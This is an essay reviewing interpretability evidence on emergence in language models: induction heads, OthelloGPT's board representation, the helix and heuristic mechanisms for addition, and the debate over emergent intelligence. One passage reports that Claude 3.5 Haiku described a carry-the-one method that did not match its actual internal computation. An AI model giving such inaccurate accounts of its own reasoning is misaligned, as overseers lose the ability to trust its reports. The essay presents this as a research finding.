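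When a language model forms an induction head, it gains a component and keeps most of its earlier computation. The head raises the probability of the token that followed the current one last time, but the final probability also depends on grammar, topic and everything else the network has computed. Knowing only that "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice would not be enough to tell whether the model would give "Dursley" a probability of 0.4 or 0.9 the next time.

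Ablations also show that in-context prediction depends on components other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in eight small open models. In the smallest, Pythia-70M, removing the top head lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, but removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at sequences in which the next token depends on more than the current one. Induction heads did worse on these sequences when the researchers removed other heads that identify the wider context, so their behavior depended on more than the current token and its earlier occurrences.

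A small attention-only model's ability to continue a repeated sequence is therefore a good candidate for an emergent capability, and the counting task is a better one. In-context learning in large models is not yet a good candidate. Induction heads contribute to it, but their rule predicts too little of what those models do to serve as an effective theory of in-context learning.

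## Board states inside a model trained on Othello moves

Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer that formed an internal representation of the Othello board after training only on moves, as a possible case of emergence through compression. Their case depends on whether the network uses this representation to make its predictions, and it involves no jump in ability or comparison between small and large models.

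### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row has an empty square followed by two white discs and a black one, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. If the last disc were white, this row would not make the move legal. Predicting legal moves therefore requires knowing the colour of each disc, which may have changed many times since a player placed it.

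In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only on sequences of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and its input did not specify that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. They trained one version on tournament games from a collection of about 140,000 and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

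On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the synthetic version had memorised games, the team retrained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

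### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. The error of a probe with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% after the model's seventh layer, or about one wrong square per board, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network.

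As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, this leaves open the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board. The untrained network is a partial answer, because its activations also carry information about the moves and the same kind of probe could not work out the board from them. A better answer came from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They stopped asking about colours and asked whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracies they report for the synthetic network are:

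| Probe | Labels | Accuracy per square |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $m \cdot t = 1$ and white when $m \cdot t = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so a linear probe cannot read the colour even if the activations contain both numbers. It can only tell empty squares from occupied ones and guess the colours, so it would be wrong on about half of the occupied squares, or 23–24% of all squares, which is close to what both teams found. The network's coding also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of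 "mine" and "yours".

A probe could still score well even if the network had not worked out any flips, because one can guess much of the board from who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore estimated how much of the board one can predict without the flips, then measured how much of the remaining gap the probes closed. On the network that Li and colleagues released, a linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap, so the activations do reflect the flips.

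### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then changed the activations to test whether the network uses this board. They chose one square and adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe read the opposite colour there. They repeated the edit in the later layers because the network tended to restore the original disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

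They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. Their linear probe for each square gives a direction in activation space that represents "mine", and they added this direction to the activations at each layer.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, possible positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
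| Li and colleagues, impossible positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |

After an edit, the network made roughly one mistake in every eight to seventeen positions. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect edits.

Krakauer and colleagues don't explain why they find the causal evidence weak, and their doubt seems too strong for the network trained on synthetic games. Changing the network's internal representation of one square changed its predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require. This happened even on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have relied on a memorised game.

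Nanda and colleagues' own results give a better reason for doubt. They compared the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network first had the right set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the midpoint of a game, the network often had the legal moves in an earlier layer. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the internal board state still changed the predictions late in the game, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. If so, the board state is a cause of the predictions but not always the only one.

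### A compact variable from an uncompact computation

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that the internal model is as compressed as the original papers implied. They cite a 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, of how the network computes the board and the legal moves.

The network seems to rely on many separate rules, each tied to particular squares, whereas a programmer would store the board as a grid, update it after every move and apply one rule in every direction from every square. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The push is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons each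 detect a few arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The analysis counted 1,036 such arrangements in the game and found single neurons in the middle and later layers that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. It did not rule out that the network also uses a shorter, more general procedure.

The number of values a variable can take doesn't determine how long it takes to describe the variable's computation. Someone who has memorised every product of two three-digit numbers gives the same answers as someone who uses long multiplication, and an accountant who uses those answers doesn't need to know which method produced them. Similarly, the network's board can be a compact variable even if thousands of narrow rules compute it. The bag of heuristics would threaten the coarse-graining criterion if the network's predictions depended on which rules had fired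 as well as on the resulting board. The same distinction matters for the heuristics that language models use in arithmetic.

The architecture may also limit how much shorter the network's solution could be. The programmer's method updates the board once per move, so a game of 60 moves needs 60 updates in sequence. The network has only eight layers and has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a single pass. It cannot reuse the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, too late to help compute the current one. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thinks it plausible that the network's solution is close to the best possible within these constraints.

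The bag-of-rules description is also incomplete. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

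They also removed only the neurons that detect one particular arrangement of discs and measured the probability of the move that this arrangement makes legal. For moves outside the central 16 squares, that probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different arrangement made the move legal. The difference suggests that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Singh, Wen and colleagues cite Maar's 2025 finding of circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow local rules of this kind.

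### Different games that reach the same board

Players can often reach the same board by making moves in different orders. If the order affects the network's predictions only through the board, the network should allow the same continuations after each of these games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test for any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Their compression score takes pairs of sequences that lead to the same state and measures how often the model accepts the same continuations after both. Two distinction scores measure how well the model finds the continuations that are allowed in one state but not in another.

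The test was designed because a high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each able to hold 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Vafa and colleagues' main example was a set of transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns that the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. But the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 for compression, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions. When they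 forced the shortest-route model to take detours by replacing 10% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. A model can therefore have a good probe result and a very incoherent map.

The Othello network trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and it still played almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The network trained on tournament games failed to treat alike most pairs of openings that reach the same board, and it broke down as soon as it was forced to make an unexpected move. The two networks had looked similar on older tests, which check for legal moves and probe for the board. The synthetic games probably helped because they were random and included many positions that good players avoid.

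Vafa and colleagues test screening off directly, and the synthetic Othello network, which Li and Nanda used for their interventions, does well. The study is therefore evidence that this network recovered an accurate picture of its world. Krakauer and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a model rarely recovers such a picture from next-token prediction, which is a fair reading of the Manhattan results.

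The 2024 study also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression on sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. The models do not seem to solve the puzzles by keeping a consistent record of which arrangements remain possible.

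In a later test of Othello networks, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and trained the models further on a few examples. A model that relied on the board should then give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position, and treat different positions separately. The models did this only weakly, and tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next.

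This makes sense given the original training. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the set of legal moves is enough to predict the next token. It isn't enough to predict the move after that, because two boards with the same legal moves can lead to different legal moves later. In Shalizi and Moore's terms, the board has the Markov property, unlike the set of legal moves. But the network reconstructs the game from the list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't need to carry the whole board through to its output. The network seems to use the board to find legal moves but not to apply it readily to other tasks.

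### Compactness, errors and novelty

The edits are good evidence that changing the variable changes the behaviour, and Vafa and colleagues' compression test is good evidence for screening off, at least in the synthetic network. The evidence on the other three of the five questions for a claimed case is more mixed.

The board is compact compared with the activations but only moderately shorter than the input. Sixty-four squares with three possible states each take at most 101 bits to specify, and a linear probe needs at most two independent directions per square to read them, or 128 of the 512 dimensions in a layer. A list of 30 moves takes no more than 177 bits. The network gains a more useful description, since the rules for legal moves are far shorter when stated in terms of the board than in terms of lists of moves.

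There is good evidence that the internal board predicts the network's correct moves, but much less evidence that it predicts the mistakes. If the network chooses an illegal move because it has one disc wrong, the probe should show the wrong disc. The synthetic network makes too few errors to test this easily. The tournament network is better suited because about one in twenty of its predictions is illegal, and nonlinear probes misread at least 9% of its squares. If most of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe reads, the internal board would explain the errors. If not, this network may choose its moves largely in other ways.

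Probes on the untrained network show that the board representation was absent before training. The representation doesn't seem to require a large network. Singh, Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hazineh and others that found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper transformers. The variable therefore appears with training rather than with size, which agrees with Krakauer and colleagues' remark that no scaling was involved.

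In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between about 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could align different models' activations, with similarity scores of 74% to 93% on synthetic games. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes gave. It seems weaker, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so what the models had in common cannot have been an accurate board. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the activations. For chess, *Emergent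 World Beliefs* (2025) describes work by Mei and others in which linear probes recovered the pieces and editing the activations changed the predicted moves as expected. That is closer to a replication of the original result.

Yuan and Søgaard's results on the amount of training data may be more useful for the question of emergence. Their models with no earlier training on language made illegal predictions 14% to 21% of the time after training on 200,000 synthetic games, 8% to 16% after 2 million, and less than 0.1% after the full set of more than 20 million. With data on a logarithmic axis, this would look like one of the sudden improvements that Wei and colleagues call emergent. The improvement could come when the board forms, or later, as the rules that compute the board become more reliable. Training more networks on between 2 and 20 million games, and probing and editing the board in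 each, would show which.

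## How language models represent numbers and add

Three research groups have looked inside language models to see how they do addition, the usual example of an ability that appears suddenly. Their findings are relevant to the condition that Krakauer and colleagues call novel bases, which requires a network to handle many cases by combining a few internal components of its own.

### What a basis for numbers would look like

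A network that stored every sum of two numbers below 100 separately would need 10,000 entries. People need far fewer because they write numbers in decimal. Ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any number, and with a rule for carrying, a table of 100 one-digit sums is enough to add any two. The digits are a basis for numbers. In a network, the basis would be a few directions in activation space, and each number would be a particular mixture of them.

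If the mixture changes smoothly from one number to the next, the numbers lie along a curve. The curve could be shaped like a spiral staircase with one step for each number and ten steps to a full turn. A step's height gives the number's rough size, and its compass direction gives the last digit. Three coordinates are enough to locate any step. Such a curve is a simple case of the manifolds that Krakauer and colleagues count among novel bases.

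### A helix in three open models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, represent numbers as a generalized helix. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The models receive each number in this range as a single token, so the input doesn't show that 36 and 46 end in the same digit.

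To find out how GPT-J represents numbers, they ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through its first layer and looked for patterns in the activations. Some patterns repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another component grew almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system is based on ten, and proposed that the activations for a number $a$ depend on nine quantities:

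$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each of the four cosine and sine pairs places the number $a$ on a circle, and $a$ itself gives the height. A fitted matrix converts these nine quantities into GPT-J's 4,096 activations for that number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix.

They then tested whether GPT-J uses this shape. Suppose the model is working on 12 + 59. They replaced its activations for 12 with the helix's version of 36 and measured how far the score for 95 rose. (The score is the raw number that the network converts into a probability.) They compared the helix with other substitutes for the activations, averaging over 100 pairs of sums. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each:

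| Substitute for the first number's activations | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The real activations, all 4,096 | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the shape is not flexible enough to fit just any data. Removing the helix's directions from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations altogether.

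The helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways. The straight-line part also broke sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Adding by rotation

Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add in this way, and call it the Clock algorithm, a name that researchers had already given to a similar method in small transformers. For 36 + 59, the calculation goes as follows:

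| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Close to 95 |

The last two rows would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so an error of 10° leaves every answer from 93 to 97 possible. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, and the same error still leaves 5 as the nearest last digit. The large circle and the line give the approximate size, and the small circles give the exact digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this is why the models don't simply add along the line, and they have preliminary evidence that GPT-J's straight-line component is too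 noisy for accurate sums.

GPT-J has 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all of them. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average values, the model still gets 80% of the prompts right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to that 1% with combinations of waves of the same four periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

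The evidence is much weaker for the rotation itself. Adding angles in terms of cosines and sines requires multiplication:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use this identity but could not isolate the step in the model. They have good evidence that GPT-J starts with two helices and ends with a third. A table of memorised combinations could also produce the third helix from the first two, so their paper's title claims more than they established.

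### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They focused on the 8-billion-weight Llama and tested all four arithmetic operations with numbers up to 1,000. They first identified a circuit, a subset of the network's attention heads and MLPs, that matters for arithmetic. When they replaced everything outside it with average values, the circuit kept 96% of the full network's performance, averaged over the four operations and measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. Because the circuit contains most of the MLPs, this figure shows that they found the right parts of the network, but not how those parts calculate.

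To learn how models do arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of them follow simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one operand is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. They call this collection a bag of heuristics and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor memorised answers.

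Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule applies to, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

The rules explained the model's mistakes less well. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. On the problems it got wrong, the rules' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, which only loosely explains the mistakes.

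### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the same sum, 36 + 59, in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name. They then traced which active features led to the answer.

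Two main paths lead to 95 when the model adds 36 and 59. One deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

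Children are taught to add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1 to the tens. The model's two paths need no separate carrying step because the estimate already includes the carried amount. The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the right answer, since only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5.

Detecting "the sum is 5" takes an intermediate step, because a single feature only adds up a contribution from each operand and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also respond to at least one of the wrong pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since their totals use the same four contributions and cannot both fall below the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues found the intermediate step in the lookup features, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the corresponding step in GPT-J.

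Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activity of chosen features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the operands' approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The results are not always this clear. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

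The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active when the model was about to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, so the year must end in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. This is much better evidence of generalization than a high score on addition problems, because the model uses the same component even when nothing marks the task as addition.

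Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features active when it produced the answer were the same as before, so its explanation doesn't match the calculation. A model's description of its method is no better evidence of its internal computation than a test score.

### One variable or thousands of rules

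The three studies give different amounts of evidence about how much of the behaviour they explain:

| Study | Main model | What the explanation uses | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Nine quantities for each number | 86% of the effect of restoring the real activations |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 3,200 neurons for each operation | 96% of performance for the wider circuit |
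| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Groups of transcoder features | Deliberately not measured for the simplified diagrams |

The percentages are not comparable because the first concerns the representation of one operand and the second concerns the parts of the network that matter.

The helix and the heuristics are partly compatible, because a neuron can implement a rule by responding to one part of a circle. On the circle with period 10, the cosine of the angle between a sum and the direction for 5 is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. A neuron that becomes active only when this cosine is above 0.9 follows the rule "the sum ends in 5", and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues compare their results with both earlier studies and regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of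 the Clock method. They also say that some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95, don't fit the description in terms of waves.

If each rule depends on its own separate pattern in the activations, the shortest description of how the model adds is the whole list of rules. But if the rules all use the same helix, nine quantities can replace most of that list. The experiments on GPT-J favour a shared helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J. Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to the main model Nikankin and colleagues studied, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

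As in the Othello network, many narrow rules may still compute a simple variable.

### An "overwhelmingly large causal graph"

Krakauer and colleagues take a much less favourable view of the mechanisms inside language models, comparing them to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way. Their evidence is the remark from Anthropic, mentioned earlier, about an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", which comes from the same paper by Lindsey and colleagues as the citation experiment. Near that remark, Lindsey and colleagues call the reuse of the addition features a striking example of a generalizable abstraction.

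Some of the complexity comes from the method. The transcoder uses separate features that are either active or inactive, and a circle doesn't divide naturally into them. Ten features for the ten possible last digits appear as ten nodes in a graph, but they could all be points on one circle, which takes two coordinates to describe. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the calculation.

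The transcoder also splits ideas that belong together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the transcoder grew, so the size of the graph depends partly on the size of the transcoder. By its error measure, the largest transcoder for Haiku leaves about 22% of the MLPs' output unexplained, which appears in the graphs as extra nodes that nobody can interpret.

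The number of nodes a graph needs also depends on how complete it should be. Completeness here is roughly the share of influence that passes through interpretable features kept in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 236 scored 0.87. Most of the nodes in the largest graph capture the last part of the behaviour, so a smaller graph could be adequate for a reader who accepts some error.

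But the tools don't account for all of this complexity. Nikankin and colleagues studied the network's own neurons and still needed thousands for each operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, even though they could describe numbers with nine quantities. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the behaviours they could explain may be simpler than the rest.

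A large causal graph is some evidence against a compact mechanism, but weak evidence against an effective theory. A graph of the collisions in a litre of air would be enormous, yet air has an effective theory. The graph's size would count against emergence if researchers looked for coarse variables and every description short enough to use predicted badly. For addition, they have found short descriptions that predict a good deal.

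### Five questions about addition

The strongest evidence is that nine quantities can stand in for the 4,096 activations that represent a number in GPT-J, and that interventions changed answers in specific ways, such as from 1995 to 1998 or from 95 to 98. The interventions covered models from different developers, although the sharpest results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the most compact description from GPT-J.

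There is less evidence that the helix predicts mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only sums that the model got right, which reduces noise but leaves out the most informative cases. GPT-J gets almost one in five sums wrong. If it answers 85 to 36 + 59, the sum's position on the helix should be nearer to 85 than to 95. If that position is correct and the answer is still wrong, the error arises later or elsewhere.

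Screening off is only partial, since the helix version lacks 14% of the real activations' effect. A more direct test would compare sums with the same answer, such as 36 + 59, 47 + 48 and 95 + 0. If the helix for the sum screened off the operands, the model would give 95 the same probability in all three cases. The two-path account gives a reason to expect differences, because the operands end in different digits and so use different entries in the lookup table, some of which may be more reliable than others.

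The hardest question to answer from these studies is whether the variable was absent earlier in training. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite research in which one-layer transformers trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) generalised when they learned circular representations. That suggests training can create such a code, but those networks were much smaller than the language models in these studies. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined finished models. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that its rules accumulated steadily. But they began at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed a jump when the ability first appeared.

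None of the three studies explains the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition. GPT-J already has the helix for numbers below 100, though it has only 6 billion weights and GPT-3's accuracy first rose at 13 billion. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for two-digit addition in a small 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the patterns were less clear. The compact code may therefore form well before a model can add longer numbers reliably, and greater size may mainly make it more precise or extend it to more digits. Fitting the helix in models of several sizes from one family, and in versions of Pythia saved before step 23,000, would show whether the code and the ability appear at the same point.

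## Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would not call a language model intelligent even if it met the coarse-graining criterion for addition, Othello and every other task that researchers test. They would call each success an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, by adapting a few ideas. They use Anderson's phrase "more is different" for capability and "less is more" for intelligence.

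### One idea for many problems

Their main example is the inverse-square law. Light from a small lamp spreads out evenly, so at distance $r$ the lamp's power $P$ covers a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, and the intensity is

$$I = \frac{P}{4\pi r^2}.$$

Light from a small source is a quarter as intense at twice the distance. The same inverse-square formula, with different constants, describes gravity, the force between electric charges and the intensity of sound in open air. Someone who understands the formula for light can adapt it to gravity with very few changes. They can also work out where it should fail. In a corridor, for instance, the walls keep sound from spreading in all directions, so it fades more slowly.

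Krakauer and colleagues use a pocket calculator as an example of capability without intelligence. It contains many efficient methods, such as CORDIC, which finds sines and cosines through a series of ever smaller rotations. But a calculator cannot notice that two of its methods have something in common, or modify one of them to solve a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician may be worse at arithmetic than a calculator, but can recognise the same structure in problems that look unrelated. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", as opposed to doing "more with more", which means adding a separate method for every new problem.

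They consider human intelligence emergent because people think in effective theories. If you know that Anna expects rain and wants to stay dry, you can predict that she will take an umbrella without knowing anything about her neurons.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think language models show emergent capability at best. Developers train these models on ever more benchmarks, using huge numbers of parameters, and nothing like evolution has selected the models for efficiency. This is a reason to doubt that the models are intelligent, but it doesn't settle the matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, reuses its addition component outside written sums, which is a small case of one idea serving several problems.

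### Kilov's reply

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Daniel Kilov of the Australian National University argues that this standard excludes most human thinking. His main evidence is a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak. Participants had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they add up only at the tumour. Participants had first read a story about a general who has to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads leading to it. He sends small groups along many roads at once. Kilov reports these results:

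| Experiment | Did participants know that the story might help? | Share who solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | 100% |
| II | Yes | 76%, including partial solutions |
| IV | No | 20% (3 of 15) |
| V | No | 35–43% |

Perhaps only one of the three people who succeeded in Experiment IV had noticed the analogy unprompted. But the group was very small, and 3 successes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 45%, so the result doesn't conflict with Experiment V.

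Kilov also argues that expertise is narrow. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Blindfold chess masters lose track of the pieces when the moves are random. Expert bridge players adapted less easily than novices when researchers changed the rules, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. He concludes that experts seem flexible because they have met a great many situations and learned a separate response to each, which is "more with more".

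Kilov uses a chess tournament from 1998 to make a similar point about mastery. Garry Kasparov had beaten an opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess, but a month later he only drew 3–3 with the same man when both players could use computers. Kilov infers that Kasparov's advantage had come mostly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which the computers now did for both players. Six games are too few to be sure of this, but Kilov's argument depends only on the weaker claim that such skills count as intelligence.

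Even scientific breakthroughs may owe less to unifying ideas than they appear to. On one theory of creativity, people produce many ideas without knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. If each attempt has about the same chance of success, some scientists will have several successes by luck. Kilov compares them to ten thousand people who each flip a coin twenty times. He estimates that about ten would get fifteen or more heads, but the correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point.

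Kilov therefore proposes that artificial general intelligence could be an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialised modules without shared principles. One module might diagnose eye diseases and another might plan deliveries. He accepts that such a system would lack emergent intelligence as Krakauer and colleagues define it, but he claims that if we call human experts intelligent, we should call the archipelago intelligent too.

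### Missing ideas and missed connections

The tumour experiment suggests that people often have the materials for the right idea but fail to connect them to the problem. Most participants who were told only that the story might be relevant solved the problem. Kilov's evidence would count most heavily against Krakauer and colleagues if it showed that people lack general ideas.

The experiment does not show when readers formed the general idea. Some may have already reduced the story to "many weak forces meet at one point", while others may have done so only after the hint. Asking people to summarise the story before they saw the medical problem would help separate the two groups.

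People can also recognise an analogy and still fail to use it, so not noticing the connection cannot fully explain their failures. Kilov describes a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak, in which college students learned to solve a problem about planting a garden and then had to apply the same method to arranging a marching band. Even when the researchers told them which numbers in the two problems matched, only 50–68% succeeded.

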